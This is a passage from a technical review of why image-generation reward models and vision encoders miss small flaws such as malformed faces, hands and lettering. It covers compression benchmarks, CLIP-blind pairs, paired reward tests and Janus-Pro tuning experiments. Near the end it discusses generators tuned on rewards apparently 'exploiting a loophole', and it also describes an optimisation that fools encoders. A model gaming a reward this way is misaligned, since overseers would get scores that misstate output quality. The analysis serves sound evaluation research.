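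Ramesh and colleagues also found that networks trained in the ordinary way make little use of fine detail, even when the input contains it. A network trained only on a band of fine detail classified more than 65% of ImageNet test images correctly, although people could not recognise the filtered pictures. When they trained a network on normal images and removed the coarse information at test time, its accuracy fell to 0.1%.

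### Small faces and lettering after compression

Many autoencoders reduce an image's width and height eightfold. A face 64 pixels wide and high then occupies 8 by 8 positions in the latent. Its 12,288 colour values become 256 numbers if the latent has 4 channels per position, or 1,024 if it has 16. A letter 20 pixels wide and high gets about 25 numbers with 4 channels and 100 with 16.

Wu, Luo and colleagues measured how well autoencoders preserve text and faces. They passed photographs containing 76,126 words and 17,700 faces through each autoencoder and resized the outputs to the original dimensions. They then ran a text-recognition model on the outputs, having confirmed that it read every word correctly in the originals. A face-recognition model compared each face before and after, with 1 as a perfect match. The results below are for processing at 1024 by 1024 pixels, and the first row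 shows the effect of resizing alone.

| Autoencoder | Numbers for a 64-pixel face | Similarity, faces of 51–102 pixels | Words read, letters of 10–20 pixels | Words read, letters of 5–10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12,288 | 1.00 | 98.4% | 95.2% |
| DC-AE (32-fold, 32 channels) | 128 | 0.45 | 48.4% | 15.3% |
| SDXL (8-fold, 4 channels) | 256 | 0.69 | 75.8% | 31.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (8-fold, 16 channels) | 1,024 | 0.94 | 95.8% | 74.9% |
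| FLUX.1-dev (8-fold, 16 channels) | 1,024 | 0.97 | 96.8% | 83.7% |

The autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX preserve faces and letters of the size in the example almost as well as resizing does. The older SDXL autoencoder loses about a quarter of the words at that size. The smallest letters remain difficult for all of them. FLUX preserves these better than Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has the same number of channels, so capacity isn't the only factor. Training on more pictures of text doesn't seem to help much. When the researchers added 230,000 of them to an eightfold autoencoder's training data, the share of readable words at 256 pixels rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

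The benchmark also confirms that squared error is a poor measure of how well small details are preserved. At 256 pixels, SDXL's autoencoder had a lower pixel error on the text images than UniTok, another compression model, but it kept only 34% of words readable, compared with 45% for UniTok.

Face similarity measures whether a face still belongs to the same person. A generator usually has no particular person to reproduce, so it can draw a well-formed face even when the similarity is low. Reward tuning normally leaves the decoder unchanged, so the base and tuned models usually have the same limit on detail. The autoencoder can then explain why both models draw small lettering poorly, but it can't by itself explain why the lettering got worse during tuning.

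### Encoders trained on captions

CLIP's training makes an image's vector more similar to its own caption's vector and less similar to the vectors of other images' captions. If two versions of a street scene fit the caption "people at a market" equally well, this objective does not directly train the encoder to give them different vectors.

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", images that look clearly different but have nearly the same CLIP vector. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point in the same direction) was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The researchers then wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly.

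For a second test, they sorted the differences into nine types, including count, colour, structure and text, and collected 15 pairs of each. An encoder passed a pair if it matched both images to the right captions. Random guessing would pass 25% of the pairs. OpenAI's CLIP passed 19.3% with a 224-pixel input and 20.0% with a 336-pixel input. The best encoder, DFN, passed 39.3% at 224 pixels but only 34.8% at 378. Larger inputs brought no clear benefit, so resizing is probably not the main cause of these failures.

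CLIP's score was below chance because the researchers had chosen pairs that CLIP confused. The test proves that such pairs exist, but it can't show how common they are among ordinary images. The search for pairs also used DINOv2 as the reference, so it would miss any difference that neither encoder detects.

Later work improved the scores, though not by much for the better encoders. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) describes a way to retrain an encoder with the help of a frozen diffusion model. The diffusion model uses the encoder's output to remove noise from the image, and training adjusts the encoder to make that output more useful. Retraining raised the score of OpenAI's CLIP from 19.2% to 33.3%. SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, went from 37.8% to 43.0%, the best result among the six encoders tested.

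SigLIP's improvement amounts to seven of the 135 pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) cautions against drawing conclusions from the score for a single type of difference, because one pair changes it by 6.67 points. The test is therefore too small to show whether newer encoders have become better at lettering.

SigLIP 2 was partly meant to fix the neglect of local detail. According to *FineViT* (2026), SigLIP 2's developers added training tasks such as predicting masked parts of the image, which force the encoder to retain local features. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that vision-language models with the new encoder outperformed those with the original SigLIP across model sizes and resolutions.

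SigLIP 2 doesn't extract everything from its input. *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision* (2026) retrains the 512-pixel version of SigLIP 2 with finer supervision. The score on HRBench, a test of fine-grained perception, rose from 43.5 to 48.3. The detail behind this gain was probably in the 512-pixel image already, but the original encoder had lost it or made it hard to use.

These tests rarely include the errors that image generators make. An encoder that can tell a left-facing dog from a right-facing one may still give almost the same vector to a normal hand and one with fused fingers.

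### Lost, or only hard to read

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that two images with opposite labels may share so many other features that a high similarity between their embeddings is justified. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.95, the two embeddings are about 18 degrees apart, and the difference between them could lie along a direction that a scoring head can use.

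Researchers can look for such a direction with a probe. They freeze the encoder, collect its outputs for many labelled images, and train a small model to predict the label from the outputs. If the probe does well on new images, the outputs contain the information. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple or have too little training data. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probes 14 encoders and compares each result with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. It treats a score close to the shuffled-label results as limited recovery, not as proof that the information is missing.

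A decoder is another way to inspect an encoder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, describe a diffusion model that generates images from a CLIP vector. One vector can lead to many different images. Features that stay the same in all of them are likely to be in the vector, and features that vary are ones the encoder may have discarded. In terms of information theory, the amount that the output φ(x) reveals about the image x is

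I(x; φ(x)) = H(x) − H(x | φ(x))

where H(x) is the uncertainty about the image beforehand and H(x | φ(x)) is what remains once one knows the encoder's output. For any decoder that assigns probabilities p_G,

H(x | φ(x)) ≤ −E[log p_G(x | φ(x))]

A good decoder can therefore show that information is present, but a poor one can't show that it is absent, because the true remaining uncertainty may be much lower than the bound. One also has to compare the decoded picture with the original, because a decoder that has learned what faces look like may produce a perfect face even if the face in the input was distorted.

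A decoder can fail to recover information that an image encoder has preserved. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026), a decoder recovered 21 of 24 short texts from one model without a separate vision encoder and 22 from another. With three models that have a separate vision encoder, including Qwen3-VL, it could locate the text but recovered none of it. Qwen3-VL can read text in images well, so its encoder presumably preserves much of the lettering in a form that this decoder could not turn back into letters.

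*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that information can be present in image features but inaccessible. It compares CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses the same frozen 336-pixel CLIP encoder. On the CLIP-blind pairs, CLIP scored 20.7% and LLaVA 49.6%. On pairs that differed in whether one object was to the left or right of another, CLIP scored 1.9% and LLaVA 93.2%.

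CLIP compares a caption with a single vector that summarises the whole image, whereas LLaVA receives a separate vector for each of the 576 patches. To test whether this explained the gap, Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA that received only the summary vector. It scored 8.7% on the left-right pairs, while a version trained in the same way on the patch vectors scored 68.9%. Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data, with the encoder frozen, did not help. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) supports the same explanation. It gets better matches from a pretrained CLIP model by replacing the single comparison with a map of similarities between patches and words.

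PickScore and HPSv2 also score an image from one summary vector. If a detail reaches the patch vectors but not the summary, a new scoring head could recover it only by reading the patch vectors. Developers could train such a head without retraining the encoder.

Probes can also miss information when the encoder is part of a larger model. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) follows object information through several vision-language models. In mPLUG-Owl, a linear probe recognised objects poorly at the end of the vision encoder but much better after the next component, which comes before the language model. That component gets its information about the image from the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained more than the first probe could read.

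*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) examines whether vision-language models can judge the slant of a surface from its texture. The full models failed, but a linear probe on the averaged vision vectors explained 83% of the variation in slant. A pattern across a whole surface survives averaging more easily than one malformed letter does.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often each cause is responsible for a wrong answer. They asked two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. They then used a probe to look for evidence of the right answer in the models' internal image vectors, and found it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

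They also derived a lower bound that allows for mistakes by the probe. Let u be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, and m the share in which the probe finds none. Let b be the share in which it finds none after the researchers have blurred or partly covered the object. They assume that the probe reports missing evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as it does after blurring. Then

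m ≥ (1 − u) · b, and therefore u ≥ 1 − m/b

For example, if m is 16% and b is 80%, the evidence was present in at least 80% of the errors. The actual bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. In a further test, increasing the models' attention to the region of the object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

If one of the reward models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B ignores an object's colour, its developers should probably examine how the later layers use the encoder's output before replacing the encoder. This may not apply to very small details, since the questions in this study were about whole objects.

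### From lost detail to damage

Even if an encoder discards a detail, tuning won't necessarily damage that detail in the generated images. The outcome depends on how the detail correlates with rewarded features, whether it trades off against them, and how the generator drifts, which encoder tests can't measure. Preference training can also change the encoder, so results from the original encoder may not apply to the finished reward model.

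*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) comes closer to showing exploitation. Its search places a few coloured dots on a blank canvas and adjusts them until an encoder's output closely matches a chosen target. This works on modern encoders, including DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. An optimiser can therefore find images for which an encoder's output is nearly the same as for something entirely different. But this search controlled the dots directly and, unlike reward tuning with a KL penalty, was not constrained to stay close to ordinary pictures.

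## Tests of reward models on pairs that differ in one detail

Even if an encoder preserves the difference between a normal hand and a fused one, the reward model may not use it. A paired test checks this directly by giving the reward model a clean image and a flawed one and seeing which scores higher. The test involves no optimisation, so it can't show whether tuning would make the flaw more common.

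Few test pairs differ in exactly one detail, which affects how to read the results. Write the clean image's lead in score as d + e, where d is the average effect of the flaw and e comes from everything else that differs, such as pose, lighting or background. If e follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the clean image scores higher with probability

Φ(d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 53% for d/s = 0.08, 68% for 0.47 and 80% for 0.84. Accuracy near 50% can therefore mean that the reward ignores the flaw, or that the two images differ so much in other ways that the flaw rarely decides the result.

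Carefully edited pairs can mislead in the opposite direction. If only the hand changes, s is close to zero, so even a tiny d gives an accuracy near 100%. In training, a slight improvement in the lighting would outweigh such a small effect. The size of the score gap therefore matters as well as its sign, but most of the tests below report only the sign.

### Faces, whole and cropped

In *FaceScore*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well older reward models judge faces. For each of about 1,000 prompts about people, they generated one image each with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Realistic Vision 5.1. Five annotators ranked the three images by the quality of the face. They were told to ignore the prompt and the rest of the picture, and to consider whether the face was plausible before considering whether it looked good. Each ranking yields three pairs.

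The researchers then scored the whole images and, separately, crops of just the face. They also fine-tuned ImageReward on 46,000 pairs of images that differed only in a face. To make the pairs, they masked the faces in 23,000 photographs and had a diffusion model repaint them slightly worse. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the annotators.

| Scorer | Whole image | Face crop |
|---|---|---|
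| ImageReward | 60.3% | 69.7% |
| ImageReward, fine-tuned on face pairs | 60.9% | 81.2% |
| HPSv2 | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 66.8% | not tested |

The fine-tuning results best distinguish the three possible causes of an unseen feature. With whole images, fine-tuning ImageReward on 46,000 new comparisons raised agreement by about half a point. With crops, training on the face pairs added 11.5 points, so the comparisons were informative once the face filled the input. A shortage of face comparisons in the original training data was therefore probably not the only reason ImageReward missed faces.

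A faulty scoring head alone doesn't explain the whole-image result well either. Liao and colleagues froze the first 70% of the backbone's layers and trained the rest, so the later layers could learn to use any facial detail that reached them. This training helped little, which suggests that the detail was lost earlier, during resizing or in the frozen layers.

But cropping both enlarges the face and removes the rest of the picture. The test images came from three different generators, so they also differed in composition, colour and how well they matched the prompt. The repainted training pairs had no such differences, so training on them would have done little to change how ImageReward responded to those features. Those responses could still have decided many of the test pairs, even if the model had learned to recognise a bad face. Placing each crop on a plain background, at the size it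 had in the whole image, would separate the two effects. If agreement rose to about 70%, the rest of the picture would be the main problem, and if it stayed near 60%, the main problem would be too few pixels in the face.

HPSv2's results weaken the explanation based on input size. HPSv2 has the same 224-pixel input as ImageReward, yet it agreed with the annotators 75% of the time on whole images, and using crops barely improved its agreement. Resizing may preserve enough of the face, or HPSv2 may have relied on something else in the image.

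In the annotators' rankings, faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the three generators, lost 85.5% of their comparisons. A scorer that always ranked its image last and chose between the other two at random would be right in (0.855 + 0.855 + 0.5)/3 = 73.7% of pairs. HPSv2 could therefore have come close to 75% by recognising the general look of the weaker generator's images. The fine-tuned model could have done the same, so its 81.2% is 7.5 percentage points above this simple baseline, a much smaller margin than its 31.2 points over random guessing.

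Liao and colleagues also excluded faces that covered 0.4% of the image or less from the training data, because repainting damaged them too badly. A 64-by-64-pixel face in a 1024-by-1024-pixel image falls just under that limit. FaceScore, the metric produced by fine-tuning on crops, was therefore not trained on the small background faces where an encoder is most likely to lose detail.

### Distorted objects and bodies

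Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair were generated from the same prompt, but one is clean and the other has a structural artifact. They counted a tie as half a correct answer. The last column below excludes ties.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy | Correct when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 42% |
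| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53% |
| ORM (checks match with the prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 74% |
| Grounding DINO (detects objects) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 78% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (their own detector) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 81% |

Guessing on 202 pairs would give 101 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. HPSv2's 108 correct answers are therefore consistent with guessing. The Aesthetic Score did worse than guessing by more than two standard deviations, and so did MANIQA, an image-quality predictor that was right on only 80 pairs. Insensitivity to artifacts alone would produce results near chance, so these two scorers must be rewarding either something about the artifacts or other qualities of the flawed images.

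UnifiedReward's overall accuracy is slightly below ImageReward's, but the two fail differently. UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 46% of pairs, and when the scores differed, it was right almost as often as the purpose-built detector. It is a vision-language model that writes out its score as a number, so a coarse scale could produce ties even when its internal representations of the images differ. During reinforcement learning, a tie would not push the generator toward either image, whereas ImageReward's 62 wrong answers would push it toward the flawed one. Grounding DINO's ties are less surprising, because an object detector would still identify a bent tennis racket as a tennis racket.

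The images in a pair differ by more than a single edit, and some published examples suggest that this affects the scores. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM, which scores only whether the image fits the prompt, also gave the flawed image a higher score, 1.0 against 0.60. If the flawed image fit the prompt better, a higher overall score could be defensible. HPSv2's result of 0.53 therefore shows that artifacts of this kind rarely determine its score, but not that they have no effect on it.

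The figure of 0.80 for ArtifactReward may be too high. The detector is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an automatically improved instruction, and its score is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains artifacts. Hong and colleagues optimised the instruction on about 200 labelled images, some clean and some flawed, and it is unclear whether any of them also appear in the 202 test pairs. Any overlap would inflate the figure, but probably only modestly, because the search left the model's weights unchanged and altered only a short instruction to look for irregular lighting and blending errors, which can't encode 200 images.

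Because the weights stayed fixed, the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL-7B evidently preserves enough information to separate most of these pairs. Reward models built on similar encoders could therefore fail because of their training or their scoring head. The result doesn't apply to HPSv2, whose CLIP encoder is different and receives a smaller image.

In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale, using five collections of generated images of people. General vision-language models were poor at detecting deformed bodies when asked directly. Without changing the models' weights, the researchers then set up a separate check for each type of error, such as a deformed hand or a missing leg. Each check used close-up crops, ten labelled examples and an optimised instruction. This raised every tested model's F1 score, which combines the share of artifacts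 found with the share of detections that were correct, by at least 45%.

Burgess and colleagues interpret this gain as evidence that the models already had the necessary knowledge. That seems right for the examples and instructions, which add no information about the image being tested. But a crop can supply pixels that the encoder would have lost from the whole image, so part of the gain may come from a better input. Burgess and colleagues also noticed that automatically written instructions tended to urge caution, such as flagging an artifact only when confident. The models already reported too few artifacts, so they did better with instructions that encouraged them to flag more.

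### Recent models and the cost of false alarms

Models vary enormously in how often they fail to report artifacts. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 vision-language models on 475 generated images with one obvious defect each and 356 comparable real photographs. Most of the defective images came from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2. For each image, four multiple-choice questions asked whether there was an artifact, which part of the picture it affected, which box contained it and what was wrong. Human raters answered nearly all the questions correctly.

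| Model | Flawed images flagged | Real photographs passed as clean | All four answers right, flawed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly every defect, but it also flagged about half of the real photographs. The smaller Flash Lite had the best balance between catching defects and passing real photographs, with 87.6% of its answers correct across both kinds of image. However, it identified both the right region and the right defect in only a third of the flawed images.

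The data include 119 pairs that come close to an ideal paired test. For each pair, the researchers repainted one body region of a generated picture until it contained a clear defect and left the rest unchanged. The correct answer to the three questions about the location and type of defect was "none of these" for the unedited version. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not answer all three correctly for any of the 119 unedited pictures. Training a generator on its answers might penalize normal hands. By contrast, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-235B correctly reported no defect in 84% of the unedited pictures but flagged only 1.5% of the flawed images.

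GPT-5.4's 4.6% could reflect a near-total failure to perceive artifacts or a high threshold for reporting them, and a yes-or-no question can't distinguish the two. A model may find an artifact somewhat more likely in the flawed image and still answer "no" for both images because neither probability reaches one half. ArtifactReward avoids this problem by using the probability itself as the score. Comparing those probabilities within each of the 119 pairs would show how much of the difference between models comes from perception and how much from their thresholds for reporting an artifact.

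### Lettering that a reader corrects or skips

For lettering, developers often use a text reader as the reward. The reader transcribes the image, and a program compares the transcript with the text requested in the prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, give the usual formula as

S = 1 − N_e/N_t

where N_t is the length of the requested text and N_e is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the transcript into it. They describe two ways in which malformed lettering can escape a penalty.

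The first is silent correction, which they call misinterpretation. Suppose a poster should read OPEN DAILY and the generator leaves out part of the P. A reader that relies on its knowledge of English may still return OPEN DAILY, so N_e = 0 and S = 1, the same as for a perfect poster. A reader with less knowledge of words might return OFEN DAILY, which has one wrong character in ten and scores 0.9. Skill at guessing damaged words is useful for old documents, but it makes a reader a worse reward.

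The second is skipping, or invisibility, in which the reader ignores a region because it is too blurred or distorted to transcribe with confidence. If the region should have contained requested words, those words are missing from the transcript and the score falls. If the region is extra, such as a smear of letter-like shapes under the poster's real text, the score stays at 1 and the unwanted pseudo-text goes unpenalized.

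Zhu and colleagues measured how well models detect malformed characters, using generated images in which annotators had marked them and synthetic examples with strokes deleted, moved or inserted. The test compares a model's count of malformed characters with the true count. The two match if the model's count is between 0.7 times the true count and the true count divided by 0.7, so if there are ten malformed characters, any count from 7 to 14 matches. The results below are F1 scores for whole images.

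| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5, a text reader | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| TextPecker, trained from Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| TextPecker, trained from InternVL3-8B | 0.87 | 0.93 |

PP-OCRv5's score of zero is unsurprising, because it is designed to output characters, not to assess their form. Before it was trained on 1.4 million labelled examples, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 81% of the well-formed English text in the test images, more than any other model without this training, but detected almost none of the malformed characters. After the training, its detection score reached 0.86. The malformed strokes must therefore survive in the model's input in most cases. Training may have changed the encoder as well as the later layers, so the improvement doesn't show which of them caused the earlier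 failures.

One version of the trained detector had an F1 score of 0.75 on ordinary lettering and 0.57 on extreme artistic styles, where a deliberate flourish can resemble an error. These pictures came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a generator not represented in the detector's training data. The test covered models that can transcribe text or answer questions about it, but not PickScore or HPSv2, which have much smaller inputs and were not trained to read text.

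*Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) also supports the account of silent correction. It reports that nearly all models failed a test with fake Chinese characters. Some replaced the fake characters in their output with the most similar real ones. Others flagged correct characters as errors.

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic printed editions and compared the transcripts with the text on the page. All five vision-language models strayed further from the page than two traditional text readers. This suggests that replacing a traditional reader with a vision-language model could make a text reward worse at catching wrong letters, even if the model reads normal text better. They also found that similar errors could depend on the image to different degrees,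 so the same wrong transcript may come from a poor view of the letters in one case and from guessing in another.

Averaging a model's image vectors can hide information about text that is present in the individual vectors. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied words hidden in the coarse light and dark areas of a picture, which people can read by squinting. With the model's weights frozen, they could hardly identify the letters from an average over all the image vectors. They did better using only the vectors from the region with the text, and better still with an exact mask of the letter shapes. These words are large and blurry, so the finding may not apply to a missing stroke in small print.

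### Strong responses to attractive faces

Despite these failures, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that several reward models respond strongly to how attractive a face is. They edited 100 portraits with a diffusion model, changing one of 40 attributes at a time by varying amounts, and scored the resulting 16,000 images. For four of the five preference models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes correlated more strongly.

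An edit meant to change attractiveness may also change sharpness or lighting. Unedited photographs avoid this problem, and on them HPSv3's score correlated at 0.35 with people's ratings of beauty. Plain CLIP and the Aesthetic Score were not trained on comparisons between generated images, and in the edited portraits attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for either. The response to attractiveness therefore seems to come from the preference data.

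Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four supposedly AI-generated faces. Two faces in each set were real photographs. Of the two real faces, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality". The effect was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so their rankings may have influenced the ratings.

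ImageReward may have had the weakest response partly because its annotators were instructed to consider fidelity and agreement with the prompt, while users of Pick-a-Pic simply clicked on the image they preferred. ImageReward also did better than HPSv2 on Hong and colleagues' pairs. However, the two models differ in architecture as well as data, so the connection to the instructions is only plausible.

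The same preferences could affect public leaderboards, which rank generators by people's votes between pairs of images. These often use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a rating difference of D predicts that the higher-rated side wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Mannering and colleagues simulated 10,000 leaderboards from their participants' rankings. In one version, the less attractive real photographs (rated 34 out of 100 for attractiveness on average) competed against the more attractive generated faces (rated 68). The generated faces finished about 124 leaderboard points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of votes. When the more attractive photographs competed against the less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by only 12 points, or about 52% of votes.

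The attractiveness ratings in the second match were closer, at 64 and 54, so the two leads are not directly comparable. The researchers also picked the faces to create the contrast. The simulation shows that attractiveness can outweigh realism in such votes, but not how much it distorts existing leaderboards, where most prompts don't ask for a portrait.

The evidence that reward models overlook visible artifacts in attractive faces is much more limited, consisting of one pair of images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced an attractive face with misshapen irises, odd teeth and overly smooth skin. GPT-Image-2 then redrew a blurred copy as an unattractive face without obvious flaws. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all gave the flawed face the higher score. PickScore gave it 20.52 and the other face 20.03, which under the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the flawed face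 62% of the time. Because attractiveness and artifacts changed together, the pair can't show whether the models missed the misshapen irises or detected them but gave more weight to beauty. Comparing the models' scores for the same attractive face with normal and misshapen irises would distinguish between these explanations.

This result is consistent with the idea that small faces lose their detail. The portraits filled images of 256 by 256 pixels, so resizing to 224 pixels removed very little detail. A reward model could respond to a jawline in such a portrait and still receive almost no information about a face at the back of a crowd. The result may also help explain HPSv2's good performance in the FaceScore test. If one generator drew both more plausible and more attractive faces, a model that favored attractive faces would match the annotators' choices without detecting any distortion.

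### Lower scores for richer images

Some reward models appear to give lower scores to images with more detail. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model expand 800 short prompts with descriptions of style, texture and setting, then generated images from both versions with six generators. The images from the expanded prompts received lower average scores from CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore with every generator. Their Aesthetic Score, which does not use the prompt, was higher.

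The decreases were mostly small. For FLUX.1-dev, PickScore fell from 22.02 to 21.90, which corresponds to a 53% chance of preferring the plainer image. ImageReward's largest drop, from 0.19 to −0.08 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, corresponds to a 57% chance.

Ba and colleagues trace the effect to CLIP's way of comparing images with text. They approximate the similarity of image v and text t as

I(v; t) / √(I(t) · (I(v; t) + I(v | t)))

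where I(t) is the information in the text, I(v; t) is the information that image and text share, and I(v | t) is everything in the image that the text does not mention. Suppose that the text contains 4 units of information and the image conveys all of them. If the image contains nothing else, the similarity is 4/√(4 · 4) = 1. If it also has 12 units of unmentioned detail, the similarity falls to 4/√(4 · 16) = 0.5. Actual CLIP similarities are angles between vectors and don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows how a penalty for unrequested detail could arise.

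A second test by the same researchers gave the opposite result. They compared images that users had preferred in Pick-a-Pic with new ones that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had made from expanded prompts. PickScore favoured the new, richer image in 75.4% of cases, HPSv2 in 71.6% and ImageReward in 58.0%. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is a stronger generator than those that made most of the older images, so the general quality of its images may have outweighed any penalty for detail. The comparison within each generator is better evidence of aversion to detail, and it shows a slight effect.

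The lower scores may also not be mistakes. Ba and colleagues treated the richer image as better by construction and did not ask people to vote on these pairs. Someone who asks for a cat may not want an ornate background, so there is some reason for a reward that measures agreement with the prompt to give that image a lower score. The images in each pair differ in additional content, such as scenery and texture, and not in whether a face or letter is correctly formed.

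If reward models do give lower scores to images with details the prompt doesn't mention, tuning a generator on those scores would push it towards plainer images. A sharper encoder could make this worse because it would pass more of those details to the reward model.

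## Training experiments in which the reward rises and detail gets worse

Paired tests show how reward models score existing images. To learn how optimisation affects small details, researchers have to tune a generator and compare its images with the base model's. Base models also draw malformed hands, so malformed hands after tuning are evidence of harm only if they are worse or more common than the base model's.

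### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues, who compiled the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, also tuned two versions of the generator Janus-Pro, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tuned each version on four rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, the prompt-matching model ORM, and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO. Each run made three passes through the training prompts, or about 3,000 steps.

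The researchers tracked eight metrics during training. In the smaller model, tuning on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPSv2, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA, a predictor of image quality. Tuning on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score but lowered the measures of correct objects and agreement with the prompt. The curves for this run stop at step 1,200 because its metrics began to collapse shortly afterwards. The combined reward gave smaller and steadier gains.

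PickScore did not rise steadily under any of the rewards. This matters most for the HPSv2 run, because PickScore and HPSv2 are very similar in design. If the images had become more appealing in general, both scores should have risen.

Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues found images with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and overlapping outlines, and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head. They identified these errors by eye and did not count them. Their main examples are shown beside images from models trained with an added artifact detector, not images from the original Janus-Pro. The examples therefore show that the errors were present after tuning, but not that tuning made them more common.

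Two automatic judges did score the original model. GPT-4o rated realism, and a vision-language model trained on human annotations rated faithfulness, or how well an image's content matches reality. The last row is for a mixture of four rewards from T2I-R1, an earlier method.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Faithfulness, 1B | Faithfulness, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.764 | 0.869 |
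| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.756 | 0.861 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.784 | 0.896 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.495 | 0.593 | 0.769 | 0.906 |

Of the two measures, faithfulness is more closely related to structural artifacts, and it changed by less than 0.04 in every run. It can change more, since it reached 1.07 in the 7B model when Hong and colleagues added their artifact detector to HPSv2. The detector's score also showed no meaningful improvement in any run that left the detector out. So the artifacts mostly seem to have survived tuning, and there is little sign that they became more common. Hong and colleagues describe the generator as exploiting a loophole, but these results don't support a claim that strong, because ideal tuning would also leave a feature that the reward ignores largely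 unchanged.

Training with HPSv2 alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452 in the 1B model but lowered it from 0.547 to 0.475 in the 7B model, so the gap between them shrank from 0.19 to 0.02. HPSv2 may have pulled both models towards the same vivid, over-saturated look, which was better than the weaker model's original pictures but worse than the stronger model's. On LMM4LMM, a benchmark that uses different judges, the score for clarity, authenticity and aesthetics also rose in the 1B model, from 0.406 to 0.424, and fell slightly in the 7B model, from 0.439 to 0.436.

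Training the 7B model with HPSv2 lowered realism by 13% of its starting value but faithfulness by only 2%. Colour, which HPSv2 detects and overvalues, therefore probably explains more of the drop than structure does. The two versions also gave different results, which is a reason for caution about experiments on weak generators, since a reward that improves a poor model's images can still harm a good model's.

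### Gradients that reach the pixels

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, while earlier experiments used the reward's gradient. In one of them, Xu and colleagues used the gradient from only the last denoising step, and training was very unstable and the results were bad.

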